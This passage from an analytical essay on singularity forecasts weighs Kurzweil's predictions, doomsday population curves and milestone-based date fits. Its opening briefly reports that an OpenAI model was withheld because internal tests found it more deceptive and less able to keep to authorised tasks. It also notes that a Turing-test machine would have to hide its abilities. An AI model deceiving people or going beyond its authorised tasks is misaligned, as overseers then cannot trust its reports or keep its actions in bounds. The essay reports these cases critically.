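Comparing versions of one company's model gives some limited evidence. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Within about two months OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model at the top of Gray Swan's table. If goodness came with intelligence, a newer model should not have fallen short of the company's standards, and its successor would not have needed fixing. The improvement suggests that conduct depends heavily on how engineers train a model and on whether they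 are willing to hold one back.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, so nobody can yet refute a believer in convergence who says the effect begins only at a level no machine has reached. These systems don't settle the pessimists' case either. A machine that learned its idea of goodness from billions of pages of human writing is not a random draw from all possible minds, and it may keep what it learned as it grows more capable. A fairer test of the convergence claim would be to train a model hard on mathematics, science and strategy, give it no training in how to behave, and see whether its conduct improved along with its scores. No company has a commercial reason to build such a model, and if Yudkowsky's later view is right, the test would be dangerous at the level of capability where its result would be most informative.

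## Kurzweil's dated predictions, 1990 to 2026

Ray Kurzweil, who called himself a Singularitarian in his 2005 book, has put dates on far more forecasts than Vinge or Yudkowsky. He came to forecasting as an inventor. In 1976 he introduced a machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people, and he later sold some of the first dictation software. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that he began collecting data on technology because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted to finish his own when the world was ready for them.

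### The law of accelerating returns

The data convinced him that he had found a law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that any single technology follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and eventually stops improving. As it slows, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve with a higher ceiling. Together, these S-curves form an exponential. In the 1950s, for example, engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, so they turned to transistors. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing since the machines that tabulated the 1890 American census. Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth.

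This works only if a replacement always arrives on time. If each ceiling is ten times the last and a new technology arrives every ten years, the joined curve rises tenfold per decade. If the technologies arrive twenty years apart, the same rise takes twice as long, and if none arrives, growth stops. Airliners went from propellers to jets to Concorde, which retired in 2003 without a successor. Passengers now fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

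Kurzweil would answer that aircraft are not an information technology. In 2001 he wrote that the law "applies to all of technology", but by 2010 he had limited it to technologies that handle information, and he noted that razors did not qualify yet. The narrower law fits the facts better, but it needs a definition of "information technology" that doesn't depend on whether a technology is still growing exponentially.

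His mathematical argument is short. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to W, and that people add to W in proportion to that power:

growth of W per year = c × W

Here c is a constant, and the result is exponential growth, but only because he assumed exact proportionality. If ideas become harder to find, so that the rate of increase is proportional to √W, W eventually rises only as the square of time. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because companies kept spending more. Kurzweil includes rising spending in a fuller version of his model, but spending cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

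He also claimed that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. His later figures contradict this, showing growth that is still exponential but no faster than in 2001. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Yearly doubling over the same eighteen years would have given a factor of about 262,000.

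### From computers to the cosmos

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extends the law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and divides history into six epochs. In the first four, atoms and molecules formed, life stored information in DNA, animals evolved brains, and people built technology. He predicts that in the fifth, people will merge with their machines, and in the sixth, their intelligence will spread from Earth and turn ordinary matter throughout the universe into something that computes. He supports this with a chart in which the gaps between milestones, from the first life to the World Wide Web, keep shrinking.

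In the 2001 essay Kurzweil called evolution "the purpose of life" and the singularity "the goal of our civilization", which sounds much like Teilhard. But he insisted that he was describing where things would end up, and that his predictions depended on economic incentives, not destiny. Companies improve their speech software, for example, because customers pay more for a better version. Such incentives explain well why chips get cheaper, but they can't explain the first three epochs, because there were no markets when brains evolved.

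Kurzweil's wider claim about the pace of progress also lacks a unit of measurement. He wrote in 2001 that the next 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the 2001 rate. Those years are now over, and nobody can say whether he was right, because there is no way to add up vaccines, phones and films.

Kurzweil took the lack of any sign of alien civilizations as support for the cosmic part of his law. He reasoned that a species that invents computers needs only a few centuries to fill its surroundings with intelligence, which then spreads at close to the speed of light. If many such species existed, some would be millions of years ahead of us and we would have noticed them, so he concluded that we are probably the first. But the lack of evidence fits equally well with other species' growth having levelled off, which would mean his law is wrong.

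*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, objects that he treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Even a century of data on the price of calculation provides little evidence about whether people will merge with computers, and none about the fate of other galaxies.

### Marking the forecasts

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In October 2010 he graded his own forecasts for 2009. He judged 115 of the 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he thought it would probably come true within a couple of years.

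He deserved many of these marks. He had predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, and by the end of 2008 laptops were outselling desktops. In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he had also expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

He marked other predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To reach nearly a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and suggested that each processor core could count as a separate computer.

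The science journalist John Rennie criticised this style of marking in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, embedded in clothes and surroundings. Rennie pointed out that if this meant only that people would carry smartphones, some of the audience already did. He also questioned the credit Kurzweil gets for foreseeing an online society in 1990, because by 1987 the French were using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Both complaints apply the rule that a forecaster gets no credit for predicting what people could already see.

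In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who defended the orthogonality thesis, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers marked on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website for volunteers, marked more harshly. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements.

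| Marked by | Forecasts | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

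The judgements for 2019 were 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 50 per cent false. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* lists five statements that every assessor who marked them called false. All five concern virtual presence or touch. One is that phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected by displays worn over the eyes, and another is that convincing whole-body simulation of touch is widely available.

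Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* quotes the two statements with the best marks. One is that the human underclass "continues as an issue", which is close to predicting no change. In the other, which is much better, Kurzweil foresaw that people would try to protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption while some database stored nearly every move they made.

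### Why the marks disagree

Kurzweil and his critics agree on most of the facts about 2009 but disagree about how many predictions there were. Counts from the same pages of the book are 108, 147 and 172. Splitting a prediction into several statements can make some of them easy to get right. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method counts this as two statements, and the second was bound to be right if the first was wrong.

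Combining statements has the opposite effect. If two of the three claims in a passage are right, a grader who marks them separately records two successes and one failure, but a grader who requires the whole passage to be right records only a failure.

Everyday words also make the predictions hard to grade. Kurzweil had predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used" in 2009, and he defended this by pointing to phone apps, some of which came out in the last months of that year. He seems to count a technology as commonly used once people can buy it, whereas most readers would expect many people to be using it. Volunteers may also have marked some predictions too low because they didn't know about new products.

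The 105 statements are also not all independent evidence, since a whole group of them failed together when virtual reality did not become popular. None of these exercises compared Kurzweil's forecasts with anyone else's. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was well above chance because the predictions were specific. He suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done worse, which may be true, but nobody collected their predictions.

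In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu made a rough comparison of the accuracy of futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. He scored Kurzweil at 7 per cent, based on a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence of 86 per cent accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The predictions of several others, including Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. Luu also scored some forecasters he remembered as good, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50 per cent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who got 100 per cent.

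A forecaster's percentage means little without some measure of difficulty. Caplan's score, for example, comes mostly from betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu also chose the good forecasters from memory, so they were likely to do well. Luu's explanation of Kurzweil's errors is more useful than his percentages. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but Luu found an annual rise of about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil also relied on the shape of the curve for chip progress without asking the engineers who were producing it. Luu recalls that chip engineers at the time expected the fastest growth to be temporary, and that undergraduates learned this in class.

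Kurzweil made a similar mistake about resources. In a passage of the 1990 book that Luu quotes, he said that chips use "insignificant amounts of electricity". The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024.

### Was he right but early?

Kurzweil's supporters often say that he gets the future right but the dates slightly wrong. Some think he is about ten years early, which would move his forecasts for 2019 to 2029. Others think everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would move them to 2039. Seven years after 2019, it is possible to check for progress. The table rechecks eight forecasts that were false or doubtful in 2019. The first three come from Armstrong's results, and most of the others appear in Kling, *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, or in a forum post, *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about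 2019*.

| Forecast for 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phone calls routinely show three-dimensional images | No |
| A distant caller can seem physically present | No, though faked video has fooled people about who is calling |
| Convincing simulated touch is widely available | No |
| Virtual reality glasses are in routine use | No |
| Three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes are a prevalent form of circuit | No, chips are still silicon |
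| People use computers mostly by speech and gesture | Partly |
| People begin to have relationships with automated companions, teachers and lovers | Yes |
| A computer costing about 6,000 dollars matches the human brain | Close on the most generous count |

The AI companions are a success. A 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media found that nearly three in four teenagers had tried one.

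The result in the last row depends on what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, from 100 billion nerve cells with 1,000 connections each, working 200 times a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with a desktop computer of the time that did 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. In 2025, 6,000 dollars would buy three of Nvidia's fastest gaming graphics cards at their launch price. Together they do about 10 million billion calculations a second at the lowest precision, which is half of Kurzweil's figure, but only about a sixtieth of it at ordinary precision.

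So "right but early" describes some of Kurzweil's forecasts about software and computing power, but there is little sign that it describes the rest. Around 2020, a reader of Armstrong's 2013 results noticed that the software forecasts were doing much better than those about new hardware and biology. The defence is also too easy to meet, because technologies seldom disappear once invented, and a forecast that one will exist can only improve with time. Even a forecaster who predicted every device in science fiction would be right but early about many of them.

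Some of Kurzweil's forecasts came true, but in a form different enough to have misled anyone who relied on them. He expected cars to drive themselves first on long-distance roads fitted with sensors. Instead, the sensors are in the cars, and self-driving cars began in towns. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, while its driverless freeway service is suspended.

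### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast is still open. Since 1999 he has said that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people who exchange typed messages with it will be unable to tell it from a human. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against him in 2002. The $20,000 stake will go to a foundation of the winner's choice.

Under the terms, three judges each spend two hours typing to the machine and two hours with each of three human volunteers, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seemed, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as those of two of the three volunteers.

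Machines already pass easier versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. The two hours allowed in Kurzweil's bet give a judge far more chances to catch a mistake. Kurzweil adds that a successful machine would have to hide its abilities, since solving hard sums instantly would give it away. Companies have little reason to build a machine that does this, so he could lose the bet even if machines become intelligent enough to pass.

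In a film Kurzweil made, the machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would then win their bet, but says that his own vision would have been "essentially correct", because Kapor thinks the machine is centuries away, if it ever comes. That is a reasonable point about whose picture of the world was better, but the predicted date would still be wrong.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil has also repeatedly predicted that AI will match people at every human ability by 2029, which is a much stronger claim. The best direct measure of progress toward that level is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard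 on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Progress in mathematics has been faster still. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) explains that three contained an error. In November, AI was used to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in the previous 33 years combined.

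Yet the same models are unreliable when given an employee's work. The research group Epoch AI tried six of them on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work. A machine that can do everything a person can do must also be able to do physical work, such as fixing a boiler.

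Taken literally, the 2029 forecast will probably fail, because three years is very little time to automate every physical trade. But a prediction in 1999 that things would stay as they were would have been far more wrong, and many experts still expect full human-level AI decades later than Kurzweil does. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 also includes 2029, but Kurzweil has kept to his date for 27 years.

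Kurzweil was partly wrong about how AI would develop. In a 2001 essay, he said the most promising method was to scan a human brain and copy its design. Nobody has done this, and the models of the 2020s do not depend on it. But he also suggested that computers built from large neural networks would learn by reading all of the world's books, magazines and scientific journals, which is very close to how companies train language models.

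### Nanobots, long life and merging

Kurzweil used the same law to forecast changes to the human body, with much less success. Two of the dates below come from The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of the 1999 book.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy every year | 2001 | 2011 | About five weeks a year in the United States since 2001 |
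| Technology can scan an entire human brain | 1999 | 2020 to 2025 | Not in the detail needed to copy it |
| Most people have neural implants | 1999 | 2020s | Fewer than one person in a thousand |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap materials | 2005 | 2020s | Nobody has built such a machine |
| Robots the size of blood cells can scan the brain from inside | 2001 | 2030 | Not yet due |
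| People connect their brains to the cloud | 2024 | 2030s | Not yet due |

The gaps are all large. In 2024 researchers published a map of every connection in a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The smallest programmable robots, which engineers in Pennsylvania and Michigan announced in 2025, are about a third of a millimetre long, or roughly forty times the width of a red blood cell.

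In 2001 Kurzweil expected the turning point for longevity by 2011. Luu found that in 2016 he gave the date as 2029, so he had postponed it by eighteen years over a fifteen-year period.

Kurzweil thought that medicine would speed up because biology had become an information technology. He was right that biological information would become cheaper to collect, and by his 2024 figures the cost of reading a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent since 2005. But Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Drug companies still have to test a drug on thousands of patients over several years, because faster computers do not change how quickly patients fall ill or recover.

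At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would take five to ten years. Effective weight-loss drugs reached a mass market about eighteen years later, much closer to Kurzweil's date than to Watson's. But they work mainly by reducing appetite, so the drug the two men were discussing still does not exist.

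Kurzweil's hopes for the outcome depend on the forecasts in this second group. In 2001 he expected superhuman machines to look after unenhanced people as "transcendent servants", partly because this would take only a trivial part of their power. That would make helping people easy, but it doesn't explain why the machines would choose to do it. He is more careful in the 2024 book, where he says that life will be profoundly better by 2045 if people deal with the dangers, and that their survival is in question if they fail. Because he allows for both outcomes, his forecast can't be scored on benevolence.

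Kurzweil still argues that AI will not be a competitor, because it "will become an extension of ourselves". That would protect people only if they connected their brains to AI before it could operate without people. His own timetable already left a worrying gap between human-level AI, in 2029, and the link to the brain, some time in the 2030s. Since then, AI has roughly kept to his schedule, but brain implants and nanobots have fallen well behind it.

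## Dates calculated from the whole of history, 1960 to 2026

Kurzweil based his date for the singularity, 2045, mainly on the falling price of computing. Other writers have tried to calculate a date from the whole of history, as Henry Adams did in 1909. In the most famous attempt, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

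### The doomsday equation

The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They started from the usual description of growth, in which N is the number of people and a is their growth rate:

growth of N per year = a × N

If a never changes, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this gives a logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow it fairly well. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for people. Because people can talk to each other, they can join forces against hunger, cold and disease, until humanity resembles "a single person playing a two-person game with nature as its opponent". A larger population should then grow faster:

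a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that the data must supply. Putting this into the first equation gives

growth of N per year = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is

N = K / τ^k

where τ is the number of years left before a fixed date and K is another constant. On that date τ is zero and N is infinite. If k is exactly 1, this is an ordinary hyperbola.

They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, and got

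N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

with the fixed date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for data that cover a hundred generations. With such a margin on the date, naming the day was a joke, and 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. They worked out that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards to find when there was only one person, and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

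The table compares the curve with later United Nations estimates. The growth rate on the curve is 0.99 divided by τ.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

In 1975 there were more people than the equation predicted, and the real total stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, so the mechanism behind the curve had stopped working about thirty years before the real total fell below the curve. Someone who checked only the totals in 1990 might have concluded that doomsday was coming early.

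Demographers call the change the *demographic transition*. Better food, clean water and vaccines first reduced child deaths, and population grew faster than ever. Then parents chose to have fewer children, as girls stayed in school longer, contraceptives became available and families moved to cities, where children cost more and earned less. Women had about five children each in 1960 and now have a little over two. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that people would multiply faster as they lived better, but in most countries they had smaller families. They also expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just over two children, but outside China most parents came down to about that number with little compulsion.

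The curve would have failed even without this change. Few countries have grown by 4 per cent a year from births alone, and the curve passes that rate in 2002. The forecast was conditional on past growth continuing, so it was a warning rather than a failed prophecy. Still, it predicted population less accurately than ordinary demography did. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was within 3 per cent of the actual figure.

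The idea behind the equation has held up better than the date calculated from it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger population produces more inventors, that everyone can use an invention at once, and that better techniques then feed more people. He tested this on regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, people had died out. There were only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals, but this is a real test of the mechanism.

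The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected in 2020 that most population figures from before about 1500 are rough guesses. They may fit a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and of industry, just as well as they fit one smooth hyperbola.

### From milestones to a date

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster in Switzerland, tried to find a law for change of every kind, from the Big Bang to the internet. Change has no unit, so he counted turning points. He collected 13 lists of major events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and one of his own, and grouped their 302 events into 28 "canonical" milestones.

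Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, which leaves

added complexity = 1 / years until the next milestone

in arbitrary units. For example, he put modern physics, cars and aircraft at 1900, and nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA at 1950. The gap is 50 years, so the 1900 milestone adds 0.020. The next gap, to the internet in 1995, is 45 years, so the 1950 milestone adds 0.022. "Complexity" here is only another way of saying how close together the milestones are.

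Modis fitted two curves to these numbers. The exponential makes each gap slightly less than half the one before. Gaps that shrink this fast add up to a finite time, so the curve, which is exponential from milestone to milestone, is hyperbolic in years and reaches infinity by about 2023. The logistic puts the fastest change in about 1990, after which the gaps grow longer. Modis preferred the logistic, which fitted slightly better. Kurzweil used the same milestones in one of his "countdown to singularity" charts in 2005, but showed the acceleration without the slowdown.

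Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, refitted Modis's list, measuring time in years rather than by milestone number. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who studies history with mathematical models, found

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829 and one per thousand years in AD 29. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.999. Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential, and Korotayev was surprised that he had not noticed it was a hyperbola, since his book has a drawing of one a few pages later.

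The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list of about 20 turning points. He and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources, and only the origin of life has the same name and date on both lists. Yet Korotayev's fit to Panov's list was nearly the same, 1.886 / (2027 − t), again with an R² of 0.999. Korotayev had been sceptical of both lists until he saw this agreement.

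The agreement on the date is weak evidence for it, even with an R² of 0.999, because two reasonable methods can give singularity dates 23 years apart for the same list. Panov had used a different method on his own list and got 2004. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, got 1981 from a list of his own.

Korotayev does not expect a singularity in 2027 or 2029 either. He thinks the date marks a turning point after which change slows down, as population growth did, and that the slowdown began in the early 1970s. The formula does not contain a slowdown, so he bases it mainly on population figures and on economists who report weaker growth. But his interpretation has the merit of being testable, since it will have failed if technological change speeds up many times over in the next few years.

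### Why the fits are so good

Almost any list whose events get closer together toward the present will fit such a formula. Suppose someone makes up seven events, at 5,000,000, 700,000, 60,000, 9,000, 800, 100 and 20 years before a chosen date. The spacing is quite irregular, since each event is between 5 and 12 times as far from the date as the next. The table shows each event's time to the date divided by the gap to the next event.

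| Years before the date | Gap to the next event | Time ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 4,300,000 | 1.16 |
| 700,000 | 640,000 | 1.09 |
| 60,000 | 51,000 | 1.18 |
| 9,000 | 8,200 | 1.10 |
| 800 | 700 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.25 |

The last column hardly varies, so the rate of events is close to 1.15 divided by the time remaining, and R² will be almost 1. This is because when each event is much further from the end date than the next one is, the gap between them is nearly all the time remaining.

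In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to the phases of the universe after the Big Bang and got an R² of 0.999996. He concedes that this is "too good", because the way the rate is defined would produce this result whatever the data, and so it is not a good test for a singularity. The same reasoning applies, somewhat less strongly, to the lists of Modis and Panov, whose events are closer together.

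The events may crowd toward the present because history is speeding up, but people also remember recent events in more detail. In an imaginary world, one important thing happens every year, so history never speeds up. Three chroniclers live there at different times. Each lists what happened 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8 years ago and forgets the rest.

| Chronicler's year | Events listed | Gaps | Gaps shrink to zero in |
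|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 872, 936, 968, 984, 992 | 64, 32, 16, 8 | 1000 |
| 1500 | 1372, 1436, 1468, 1484, 1492 | 64, 32, 16, 8 | 1500 |
| 2000 | 1872, 1936, 1968, 1984, 1992 | 64, 32, 16, 8 | 2000 |

All three chroniclers find a perfect acceleration toward a singularity, and each places the singularity in their own lifetime. Two chroniclers who lived at the same time and never met would also agree, just as Modis and Panov nearly agreed.

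The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed this problem in his own forecast. In a 2006 essay he measured history in lifetimes of 80 years and found that the great events fell 512, 256, 128 and so on lifetimes before a date he called Omega, which he put at about 2040. He placed the spread of people out of Africa about 40,000 years before Omega and the first civilisations about 5,000 years before it. The remaining time continues to halve, with later steps in 1960, 2000, 2020 and 2030. He then asked whether the pattern was only a by-product of how people allocate memory, giving the last few decades about as much space as the centuries before them. He suggested that this might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near.

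Modis (2012) describes a similar doubt in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. When a woman told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that people do not forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten one. This is partly convincing, but a milestone can also be lost by ending up inside a larger cluster. Modis's 2002 list puts the fall of Rome and the spread of Islam in one entry, and its next entry is the Renaissance, about 900 years later. In those centuries people in China invented printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. The list has three milestones for the last hundred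 years. Only one of the 12 lists he took from other people covered the twentieth century, which is one reason he added his own.

The objection weakens the population curve much less than the milestone lists, which depend on someone's judgement of what was important. A person counts toward the total whether or not anyone remembers them, and population growth did accelerate for most of recorded history, even if the early figures are poor.

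### Did AI come ten years early?

Modis deserves credit for publishing dates that could fail. His two curves made very different forecasts for the milestones after the internet.

| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis (2020) updated the 2002 paper under the same title, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, and wrote that an exponential trend would have required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, raised the number of missing milestones to five. He suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering for 2033. He also mentioned a gloomier guess by Paul Boyer, a Nobel Prize-winning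 biochemist who had supplied one of the lists. Boyer guessed that the next milestone would be the devastation of other species and the environment, and that the one after that would be the disappearance of humans.

In the 2025 paper, written after language models became popular, Modis counts AI as a milestone dated 2023 and says it came ten years early. His list now has 14 milestones instead of 28 and starts with the taming of fire instead of the Big Bang. He got 25 of the 128 events behind it from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. He now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he keeps the list and gives the date as around 2050.

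If AI in 2023 is the milestone, Modis's logistic forecast missed by ten years and the exponential forecast by fourteen. A simple forecast that the last gap of 45 years would repeat gives 2040, which misses by seventeen. The logistic forecast was the closest of the three, but this comparison rests on a single event whose date Modis chose himself.

However, the miss counts against his theory that change had peaked in about 1990 and that the gaps would now lengthen or at least stop shrinking much. On the new list the last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the latest is the shortest in history. By his own definition, complexity was still rising faster than ever. The new fit accounts for this by moving the peak to somewhere between the internet and AI.

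It is also hard to say that the exponential's milestones never came, because nobody decided beforehand what would count. A defender of the exponential could claim the iPhone (2007), gene editing with CRISPR (2012) and the design behind today's language models (2017) as near hits. Modis would presumably call these too small. But his 2026 list includes the entry "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", so the successors of the woman's Facebook are now part of a milestone.

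The forecast for 2050 will be a weak test of his bell-shaped curve, because the curve and a simple repeat of the 28-year gap both put the next milestone in 2051. The two forecasts first differ on the milestone after that, which the curve puts in 2085 to 2092. A comparable milestone in the 2030s would count clearly against him.

Modis's other logistic forecasts are a reason for caution about this one. In 2012 he wrote that growth in internet use was over for the time being. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years, and said a new wave might follow after a lull. No lull came, and 76 per cent of the world's population is now online. In the same chapter he fitted one logistic curve to world population since 1900, which levels off at under 10 billion people, and another to world population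 since the time of Christ, which levels off at 1,750 billion in about the year 2700. He gave a margin of 75 per cent for the larger figure, but it is more than a hundred times the smaller one.

### Economic output and the broken feedback

Economists' measure of change, the value of everything people produce, is better than milestones. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He included random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky century could affect all later growth. In the model's middle forecast, output becomes infinite in 2047.

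Roodman did not believe this would happen. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than in the usual models, and that it could speed up enormously or collapse. He also noted that recent growth had been slower than his model predicted. World output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year for decades without accelerating. The early output figures add little to von Foerster's population estimates, because economists calculate them largely by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at income per person.

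William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018, looked for signs of acceleration in recent data instead. In a paper published in 2021, he asked what would happen if computing kept getting cheaper. If computers can easily replace workers and other equipment, firms will use more of them, their share of the economy will rise, and growth will speed up. If computers are useful only together with things that improve slowly, those things will hold growth back. Nordhaus tested, among other things, whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests found no sign of an approaching singularity, and the rest suggested that one was about a century away or more. His data show that acceleration had not begun before the recent boom in AI, but they don't rule out that AI could cause it.

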